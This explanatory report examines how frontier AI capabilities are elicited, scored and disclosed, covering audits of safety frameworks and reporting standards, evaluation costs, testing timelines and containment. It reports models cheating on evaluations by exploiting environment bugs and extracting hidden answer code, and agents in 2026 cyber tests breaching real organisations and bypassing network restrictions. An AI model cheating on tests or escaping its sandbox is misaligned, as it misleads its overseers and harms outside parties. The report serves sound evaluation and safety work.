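METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that evaluators can identify cheating and still not know what score to report. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Few people would dispute that this was cheating, but evaluators still don't know whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and each way of calculating the time horizon assumes a different answer.

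| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | An honest attempt would always have failed |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | An honest attempt would have gone about as well as similar runs without cheating |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated | An honest attempt would always have succeeded |

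The confidence intervals cover chance variation within each treatment but not the uncertainty about which treatment is right, which is larger here. A reader who saw only the first row would think 40 hours was a reasonable upper limit.

The same thing happens with a simple pass rate. If an agent has s honest successes and c cheating runs out of n, and a share h of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly, its true score is

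(s + hc) / n.

With 50 honest successes and 20 cheating runs out of 100, the score is 50 per cent if h is zero and 70 per cent if h is one. Discarding the cheating runs gives 62.5 per cent. Reading the 20 transcripts more carefully would do little to narrow the range between 50 and 70 per cent, because an agent that takes a shortcut early leaves no record of how it would have done the work.

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was much wider. The 71-hour figure discards the runs in which the model cheated, and assumes that without cheating it would have done as well in them as in its honest runs. That assumption is doubtful because models may be more likely to cheat on tasks they cannot otherwise do, in which case the figure is too high.

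METR considered none of the three figures robust. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Clearer rules might also help. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of a high cheating rate may come from the test.

### Which labels can support a corrected score

Evaluators can reliably classify a failure as spurious or genuine when its cause leaves a clear trace and a simple check shows whether removing that cause changes the result.

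| Type of run | Can a reviewer recognise it? | What would show whether it changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | Yes, with very few errors in Dubois and colleagues' example | Running a refusal-free version of the model |
| Crash or missing tool | Usually, from error messages | Fixing it and rerunning, with unrepaired reruns for comparison |
| Impossible task | Often not from the agent's transcript | Running a known solution in the same environment |
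| Giving up early | Yes, but the reason is often unclear | Restarting from that point with an instruction to continue |
| Poor reasoning | Only by judgement | No quick check; further elicitation might or might not help |
| Trade-off failure | Only by judgement | Testing the repair on many other tasks |
| Cheating | Usually, once someone has found it | Closing the loophole and rerunning |

Explicit refusals, crashes and impossible tasks are therefore good candidates for correction, provided that the evaluator does the check rather than assuming the agent would have passed. Giving up, poor reasoning and trade-offs are not good candidates, at least when the evaluator has only a transcript. Some of these failures are among the most common. "Bad reasoning" accounted for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's failed runs, and several models in AISI's study often gave up.

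An evaluator who has to report before doing these checks can give a range, counting the doubtful runs as failures at one end and as successes at the other. If the whole range falls on one side of a capability threshold, the labels on those runs don't affect the decision. If the threshold falls inside the range, the evaluator needs more runs, because another reviewer probably couldn't tell from the same transcripts what the agent could have done.

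## How consistently the guidance is followed

To check whether a developer follows the guidance on elicitation, an outsider would need to compare what the developer promised, what it reported, and what its staff did. Usually only the developer knows in full what its staff did. Suppose a developer has promised to use the best available scaffold, and it reports a score of 42 per cent "with an agentic scaffold" in its system card. The published sentence would be the same whether the evaluators spent six weeks on that scaffold or copied it from a tutorial in an afternoon.

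If a report gives little detail about elicitation, readers can't tell whether the elicitation was weak. More generally, Brundage (2026) complains that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether frontier AI developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Most audits have examined developers' promises and reports, because those are what outsiders can read.

### What developers promised

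In December 2025, SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers marked each framework against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 marks, so a developer can dispute any of them.

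Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall, with 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. SaferAI suggests that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI.

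These totals combine the criterion on matching an attacker's effort with many others, such as whether the board oversees risk, so a developer could make a strong promise about elicitation and still get a low total. Anthropic also rewrote its policy two months after the audit, so its score applies to a version no longer in force.

The audit found that most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions. Hardly any record of a developer's conduct could show that it broke a promise to retest a model "as appropriate", whereas anyone could check a promise to retest every six months. SaferAI also found that some developers had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, readers can't easily tell whether a developer had a good reason for a change or was backing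 away from its commitment.

The law may encourage vague promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that did only two rounds of iteration would probably not be in violation if it had promised "suitable elicitation", but one that did eight could be if it had promised ten. Cautious lawyers will therefore advise vague wording unless a regulator also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

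SaferAI acknowledges that it scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that the scoring involved judgement, and that a framework may not reflect what a company does. Some developers may do careful elicitation that they never promised. An internal audit team could use the test logs to check whether a developer did what it promised, but seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving such a team.

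### What a report should contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose when they publish dangerous capability test results. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and two of the eight authors worked at METR. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to tests of cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement.

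STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives for different kinds of test. Each has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. Three criteria deal directly with elicitation.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether its safeguards were complete or reduced | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how far those differ in capability from the released one |
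| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the evaluators tried to get past them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try |
| Elicitation methods | How they prompted the model and sampled its answers, any fine-tuning, and what tools and scaffold they used | A detailed account that includes how they designed the prompts, the fine-tuning data, the sampling settings, and the caps on tokens or time |

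A developer that tests only a version of its model without safeguards could understate what the released model can do, even though testing that version seems more cautious. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may damage its performance.

They also give sample text from an invented report, which shows why the sampling method belongs in the minimum. In it, the evaluators generate five answers to each question and keep the best one. If a question still gets a low score, they try up to three more times with different prompts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each independent try would score 57 per cent under this procedure. A reader needs to know the procedure to work back from 57 to 10 per cent, and might otherwise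 take 57 per cent for the model's usual performance.

STREAM lists the token cap only under full credit, not in its minimum requirements. That would be a serious gap in a standard for cyber tests, where a larger cap can lengthen a model's time horizon several times over. A developer could meet the minimum by reporting a result from either a small or a large cap, without saying which it used. Anyone extending STREAM to agents should add the token cap to the minimum requirements.

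In the sample text, the fictional developer also says that six researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation, and describes reading transcripts for spurious failures and for faults in the environment and scoring. The criteria do not require all of this. A developer has to describe how it designed its prompts, but not how many rounds of iteration it did, how many failures it judged spurious, or how many broken tasks it found. It could plausibly get full credit on elicitation and still give very little information to METR's third-party reviewer, who wants a reason for every failed run.

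Several of the other criteria partly make up for this. Evaluators must say whether they repeated the test under different conditions, such as with and without a tool, and give the results if they did. They must give a measure of statistical uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. They must state which scores would count as evidence for or against the dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. If a developer set a cut-off of 60 per cent after the model had scored 58, it would have to disclose that it chose the cut-off afterwards, and readers could see that it may have done so to keep the model below it.

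McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures how well a developer describes its test, not how good the test was. An evaluator who reported trying one prompt for an afternoon, with no tools, could get full credit for describing the prompt. The disclosure would still be useful, because it would stop most readers from trusting a low score on the test.

### What evaluators report in practice

The largest audit of reporting, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers benchmarks of every kind. It combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template, the maximum output length and whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

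At least one of these basic settings was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties had provided 16.6 per cent of the settings and the developers none.

There is reason for some caution about the zero. Ghosh and colleagues took the settings from a community repository that gathers results from many sources, so a blank may sometimes mean that nobody copied a setting from the original report. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to dangerous capabilities, and a developer may describe a biological weapons test more carefully than a mathematics exam. The comparison between developers and outsiders is harder to dismiss, unless the repository's contributors copied settings less thoroughly from developers' reports than from outsiders' reports.

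Missing settings matter more because other people rarely repeat the tests. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases. If a developer reports 38 per cent and an outsider reports 47, nobody can tell without the settings whether the outsider used a better prompt, a larger budget or a different version of the model.

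Ghosh and colleagues left items such as commitments made before a run, pilot studies and midway changes out of their audit. They wanted to cover only what evaluators are likely to publish, and suggested recording the rest elsewhere, for example in a preregistration. This is practical, but it excludes much of what elicitation guidance covers. For example, a perfect score would not show whether the evaluators had read any failed transcripts.

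Developers' reporting also appears to be getting worse. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites figures from the 2026 AI Index showing that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases. The index covers far more than testing, so it can't show that disclosure about elicitation in particular has declined.

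### Researchers with no threshold to stay under

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers suggests that academic researchers often don't report elicitation much better than developers do, even though no model release depends on their results. Developers' motive to keep quiet about weak elicitation may therefore not be the main cause of poor reporting.

They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, and 18,574 met their criteria. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

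The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best available, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4 per cent of the papers they could read in full gave one. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimates may have made the gap look larger than it was, or researchers who record the date may also be more likely to test newer models.

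The findings on settings bear more directly on elicitation. Among full-text articles about reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that AI fails at diagnosis cannot tell whether the researchers tested a small, cheap model with no tools and with reasoning turned off.

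Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could add up. If a test falls short in nine separate ways, and each leaves the model with 90 per cent of the performance it would otherwise have had, the result is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39,

or 39 per cent of what the best set-up would have shown. They also try the calculation with figures from published comparisons and get about 12 per cent. That version is weak evidence, because four of its factors compare different models as well as different settings. The shortfalls also would not simply multiply in practice, since a good scaffold can make up for a missing tool.

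The audit did not rerun any of the tests, so it can't show how many of the papers reached the wrong conclusion. It also doesn't establish why researchers chose the models they did, though it lists publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons. It did find that researchers with no capability threshold to stay under also use weaker models and leave out basic settings. An omission in a developer's system card therefore isn't good evidence of bad faith by itself, because carelessness, cost and habit can also lead to omissions.

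Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, and want journal editors to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. Academic publishing has an advantage here because an editor can send a paper back until it includes the missing settings, whereas a developer publishes its own system card and often nobody outside the company has the power to refuse it.

### How the authors of the guidance report their own tests

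METR and AISI expect a lot from other evaluators, so it is fair to judge them by the same standards. The table compares METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with AISI's study of nine models on cyber tasks, both from late 2025.

| Detail | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Named | Labels such as B4 in place of names |
| Scaffold and tools | METR's standard scaffold, plus a trial of OpenAI's Codex | A loop with five tools on an isolated Linux machine |
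| Attempts | 385 runs checked for cheating | Ten at each of 71 tasks, for every model |
| Analysis of failures | Staff read many of the failed runs | Staff read failed runs from ten tasks and searched all the transcripts |
| Faults found | Seven faulty tasks, with a second score that leaves them out | Refusals and related behaviour, by model |

AISI also published its cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. These disclosures are much better than those the audits found elsewhere. Readers of METR's report can see how much the faulty tasks lowered the time horizon and decide which figure to use.

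AISI's study would fail STREAM's criterion on model versions, because readers can't match "B4" to a product. An outside tester may have to keep a developer's information confidential, and AISI wrote the study to show how to analyse transcripts, which doesn't require model names. But the model that refused in almost a third of its attempts may be one that a reader uses every day, and someone may include its low score in a comparison without mentioning the refusals.

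The table describes the final runs. It doesn't show how many versions of the agent the teams tried first, or what they dropped. The International Network now tells evaluators to record such attempts.

Both organisations have also departed from guidance on getting the best performance out of a model. METR left the faulty tasks in its main result, and AISI kept its low token cap. But each published its reason and a higher figure, so readers still had most of the information they needed. If a developer does the same without disclosing it, readers get a score that is too low and have no way to correct it.

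METR relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance about elicitation techniques, which is a different kind of gap. Even a careful outside evaluator may have to take the developer's word for part of what it reports about the developer's work.

### Which omissions have a good reason

Evaluators increasingly agree that they should disclose how they ran a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks them to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. A wider effort, Evals-Consensus, set out to build agreement with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preregistered protocol with participants from government, academia, industry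 and evaluation practice. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project has published its first guidance, along with a public statement of support from individuals and organisations. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations.

Signing such a statement takes little effort. Critics can quote it when a signatory publishes a score without its settings, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed what they publish. The government institutes also still have to decide what evaluators should withhold. AISI lists this among their open questions, because disclosing methods can help someone else reproduce a dangerous capability.

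The developers' worries about security and trade secrets apply to published reports as well as outside testing. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. McCaslin and colleagues add that many teams write these reports under severe time pressure from a pending commercial release.

Each reason covers some omissions and not others.

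| Detail | Harm from publishing it | What a developer could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, token cap, number of attempts | Very little | Publish |
| Number of refusals, crashes and broken tasks | Mostly embarrassment | Publish |
| Rounds of iteration and staff time | Competitors learn roughly how large the team is | Publish approximate figures |
| Scaffold | Competitors could copy it, and so could attackers | Describe it in outline and give the score with a public scaffold too |
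| Test questions | Later models may learn the answers, and some questions are dangerous in themselves | Publish one redacted example and say whether it is typical |
| Prompts and training data for dangerous tasks | May help an attacker | Withhold, but show to a trusted outsider |
| Methods for getting past safeguards | Directly helps an attacker | Withhold, show to a trusted outsider, and publish the hours spent |

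Secrecy and safety are good reasons to withhold the items lower in the table, but not those at the top. Almost every result in Ghosh and colleagues' audit omits some of the settings that are most harmless to disclose. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer allowed ten attempts and 20 million tokens.

Time pressure excuses only some omissions from a report. The token cap is already in the configuration of the testing software, and someone can copy it into the report in a minute. Classifying the failures in 500 long transcripts may take weeks, so a team with a release on Friday may not manage it, but it can still write that it did not analyse the failures. McCaslin and colleagues take this approach to repeat tests under different conditions, allowing full credit for a developer that did none if it says so and explains why.

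For details that are too dangerous to publish, they suggest that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. This deals with the safety objection fairly well, but the statement's value depends on what it contains. From "We reviewed the elicitation and consider it adequate", readers learn only that somebody looked. They can judge what the reviewer could have caught if the statement is more specific, such as "We read 200 transcripts and the record of 14 rounds of iteration, and found no refusals that the evaluators had failed to correct".

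A report can meet a reporting standard and still be false. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. To catch similar deception in a capability test, an outsider would have to compare the published report with the test logs.

Checking whether a developer followed the guidance need not mean reading every log. Suppose a developer reports that every run had a cap of 20 million tokens, but a tenth of the runs had a much lower one. An auditor who opened 29 logs at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one run with the lower cap. The auditor would learn much less from the same sample about whether the team had tried hard enough, because the logs of the final runs do not include ideas that nobody tested.

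## What good-faith elicitation costs

Thorough elicitation takes money, skilled staff and time with a model before its release, and an evaluator who skips part of it can blame a shortage of any of these. When METR (2024) drafted its example protocol, it wanted a small team to be able to finish in around a month with a few million dollars, and the total cost to be small compared with that of training a frontier model. METR had not yet run a full evaluation that way, so these targets were untested.

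### Computing

The computing can be cheap. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt in its March 2026 cyber tests, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100.

Good-faith elicitation is expensive because it requires many runs. Suppose an evaluator has 78 tasks and makes ten attempts at each. At $10 a run, the test costs $7,800, and repeating it for five versions of the agent costs $39,000. Trying the first four versions only once per task, and the last version ten times, would reduce the total to $10,920. But with only one attempt per task, the evaluator would find it harder to tell which version was best.

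METR's 2024 protocol allows much higher spending. It says the computing budget for a task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour needed to complete it. If skilled labour costs $100 an hour, the budget would be at least $200 for an hour-long task and $25,600 for one that takes 128 hours, the typical length at METR's highest difficulty level. Ten attempts at each of ten such tasks could cost $2.56 million.

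An agent may not use its whole token budget, or benefit from doing so. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than METR had used in any earlier evaluation, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It had raised the limit partly because OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's scaffold relied on, which made the agent use more tokens per action.

Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones, because they often continue until they reach a limit. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of whether models can write advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check, reports its costs in unusual detail. Its 3,069 runs, across nine models, cost $125,606. Failures averaged about $57 each and successes about $28, so the 45 per cent of runs that failed accounted for 62 per cent of the total cost.

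The 59 tasks that no model solved took almost a quarter of the money. An evaluator who dropped them to save money would miss the first time a model solved one, which is the result the evaluator most needs to see in a dangerous capability test.

### What happens as tasks get longer

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI compared the length of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The results roughly followed a power law. If t is the time a skilled person needs and N the number of tokens,

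N = a × t^β,

where a is a constant and β, the exponent, is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If β is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If β is 0.7, it needs about 62 per cent more. Going from an hour's work to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by between 13 and 40.

AISI also gives a rougher summary, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These figures can fit an exponent of 1, for example at about 420,000 tokens for a minute, 25 million for an hour and 1 billion for a 40-hour week. At first glance, though, they look much steeper than the 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour that an exponent of 1 allows.

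Some long tasks need far fewer tokens than that. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete it. At that rate, a week's work would take only 50 to 60 million. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. An evaluator planning for week-long tasks therefore can't predict the cost to within a factor of ten.

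The table shows how the cost of the 78 tasks would grow if every attempt used its full token budget. It assumes a price of $1.20 per million tokens, the rate AISI would have paid if a $60 run had used all 50 million.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Ten attempts at 78 tasks | Five versions of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $60 | $46,800 | $234,000 |
| 250 million | $300 | $234,000 | $1.2 million |
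| 1 billion | $1,200 | $936,000 | $4.7 million |

Few evaluators have 78 week-long tasks. Ten attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost $120,000 at the highest price in the table, but the cost per attempt is likely to keep rising. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued, an evaluator who always tested at the limit of models' ability would need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens per attempt each year as the year before.

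Newer models offset some of this cost by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, with one of the largest savings on cyber tasks. But the models improved more consistently in how many tasks they could solve than in token efficiency. Falling token prices also help, unless the evaluator is matching an attacker's dollar budget. In that case, the same money buys the attacker more tokens, so the evaluator has to allow more as well.

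Evaluators can save money where extra effort brings little. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and measured how many submissions produced 90 per cent of the resulting gain. Three were enough on their mathematics and medical benchmarks, but 12 or 13 were needed on Humanity's Last Exam. On command-line tasks, models needed 5 if told whether each answer was right and 14 if not. Capping every test at three submissions would therefore badly understate ability on some of them.

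### Staff time

In *Resources*, the page that introduces its 2024 guidance, METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could do the recommended elicitation within a month. It also warned that finding and correcting failures at test time might take a lot of labour, since its guidelines require a written explanation for every imperfect run.

AISI's 2025 study of nine models produced 6,390 transcripts. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take 1,065 hours, or about 27 working weeks, and cost $106,500 at $100 an hour. Ten minutes is quick for a transcript of 400 messages, because it leaves a second and a half per message. At $10 each, the runs would have cost $63,900, but they probably cost less because AISI used a much smaller token budget.

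Automated scanning can cut the reading time considerably. Suppose a scanner flags a tenth of the transcripts for a person to read, and staff also label 400 transcripts by hand to check its accuracy. At ten minutes per transcript, this takes about 173 hours instead of 1,065. METR avoided a larger share of the reading when it monitored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating, because staff had to read only the 27 runs flagged out of 385.

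People still have to decide what to look for and label a sample by hand to check the scanner, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks. They also have to read failed and unusual runs for problems that nobody thought to scan for. And they still have to judge whether an agent's poor reasoning has an easy fix, which is the hardest part of METR's procedure.

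As models improve, evaluators also need experts to write new tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this cost may rise faster and faster as models become more capable, with each new set of tasks costing more than the one it replaces. Fewer people can write the harder tasks, and training more of them takes years. The paper assumes this acceleration rather than measuring it, but the shortage of long tasks at both METR and AISI fits the argument.

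### Calendar time

Although a team can buy more computing, it usually can't buy more days with an unreleased model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that evaluators and developers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked some of it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
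|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks, or 15 days according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
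| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table includes only cases with published figures, so they may not be typical, and it doesn't show how many people worked on each model. Still, most of the periods are much shorter than the month that METR allowed for an experienced team. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Only GPT-5 clearly came close. METR had access to it for four weeks before release, or about 20 business days, and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation.

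A short access period limits how many times an evaluator can improve the agent. Suppose each round takes two working days, one to run the agent and one to study its failures. An evaluator with three working days can finish one round. Addressing METR's five biggest causes of failure one at a time would take ten working days, before the final test. More computers would shorten the runs, but each round still depends on what the evaluator learned from the last.

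Some evaluators have responded by claiming less. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and declined to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Both decisions were honest, but in each case the developer could still release the model on schedule.

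Developers can give evaluators more time without delaying a release by sharing an earlier version of the model, but the final version may turn out to be more capable. An evaluator could spend three weeks building and tuning the agent on the early version, then use the last week to rerun the tests on the final one.

### Containment

Full-strength elicitation also makes an agent harder to contain. The evaluator removes the agent's refusals, gives it hacking tools and improves the scaffold until the agent stops giving up. A budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million lets it keep trying for much longer when it meets an obstacle. These changes may also make the agent good at escaping its sandbox.

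In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July. In August, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

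Other developers had similar failures. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

The incidents interrupted testing as well as training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused many evaluation jobs in August while it moved them to more secure systems. In September, after an agent bypassed network restrictions during a training run, OpenAI announced a wider pause that included tool-use evaluations of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

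Evaluators can no longer assume that an agent will stay within its task, so they have to design the test environment for an agent that might try to leave it. They have to separate agents from one another and from the outside world, check the configuration before each run, and have someone watching who can stop the run. The International Network advises disabling internet access wherever the task doesn't need it. If the task does need it, the evaluator has to build a realistic copy of the relevant websites and services. A poor copy could make a capable agent fail, and the evaluator would then have to find and correct that spurious failure too.

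AISI's average of $10 a run is therefore a poor guide to the whole cost of a cyber test. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost, which would be about $7,800 for a $39,000 test, much less than the salary of one security engineer. The bigger expense is probably building and staffing the secure environment, and most of that cost is the same whether the evaluator does 10 runs or 10,000. A frontier developer or a government institute can spread it over many tests, but a small outside team that tests two models a year may have to work on the developer's systems instead.

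### Who can afford it

A university group could pay $39,000 for tokens, but it could not buy a refusal-free version of an unreleased model. Outside testers depend on developers for that access, and often for computing too. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. Free tokens remove much of the computing cost, but the evaluator still has to find the staff.

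Developers can afford the direct costs. If a developer spent $300 million on training a model, a $3 million evaluation would add 1 per cent to that. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, holding it back for three extra weeks of testing would cost $105 million in lost or postponed revenue. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to shorten the testing than to reduce the number of tokens it uses.

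The other side of the comparison is the harm from a missed capability. Let C be the cost of the extra elicitation, H the cost of the harm and Δp the amount by which the extra work reduces the chance of that harm. The work is worth doing if

Δp × H > C.

OpenAI's governance framework covers single incidents that cause $1 billion in losses. For harm of that size, $3 million of elicitation pays for itself if it lowers the probability by 0.3 percentage points. Including the $105 million delay raises the required reduction to about 11 points. For harm of $200 billion, which is closer to the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a reduction of about 0.05 points would justify both the testing and the delay.

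Nobody knows Δp well enough to decide how much testing to do with this formula alone. Extra elicitation also prevents harm only if the developer responds to a high score with better safeguards. But the calculation shows why a developer and the public might disagree about the right amount of testing. The developer bears the burden of the delay, while most of the harm from a missed capability would fall on other people.

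### Cheap screening first

Evaluators can reduce the total cost by giving every model a cheap test and saving full elicitation for those that come near a capability threshold. METR similarly suggested in 2024 that if researchers could find cheaper tests whose results had a roughly known relationship to those of the full evaluation, they could reserve the full version for the highest-stakes decisions.

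Suppose a developer produces ten new models and updates in a year. Full evaluations at $3 million each would cost $30 million. If a screening test costs $50,000 per model and only two models come close enough to the threshold to need a full evaluation, the total falls to $6.5 million. The developer can also release the other eight models sooner.

Fewer runs are enough when a score is far from the threshold. To be reasonably confident that a score really is below it, an evaluator needs roughly

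n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent runs, where p is the success rate and d is the distance to the threshold. With a success rate of 40 per cent, that is about 23 runs if the threshold is 20 points away, 370 if it is 5 points away and 2,300 if it is 2 points away. Under METR's protocol, an evaluator whose margin of error includes the threshold has to keep repeating the tasks until it no longer does, or treat the model as having crossed it. For a score only 2 points below, accepting the stronger safeguards may be cheaper than paying for the proof.

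A screening test can miss a model that needed the full evaluation. To avoid this, the developer has to set the screening trigger below the real threshold by at least as much as full elicitation might add. If the threshold is 50 per cent and full elicitation added between 10 and 20 points to earlier models, the developer might set the trigger at 30. A new model could then score 27 in the screening but 52 after full elicitation, and the developer would release it without running the full evaluation. This could realistically happen because newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets than the older models used to set the trigger.

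Some ways of making the test cheaper are therefore safer than others. Using easier tasks is fairly safe, because a model will usually pass them before it can do the dangerous ones, so the developer gets an early warning. Running fewer attempts makes the score less precise, but the developer can calculate by how much and lower the trigger to match. Weakening the elicitation is much riskier, because a single broken tool or frequent refusals could reduce a capable model's score to almost zero. Even a cheap screening test should use a working scaffold and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and someone should read a sample of the failures.

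The International Network treats it as an open question whether versions of tests that use fewer resources count as good practice. Developers could help answer it by running the full evaluation on a random sample of the models that pass the screening. If full elicitation raises those models' scores by more than the developer allowed for, the trigger is too high, and other models that fell below it need retesting.
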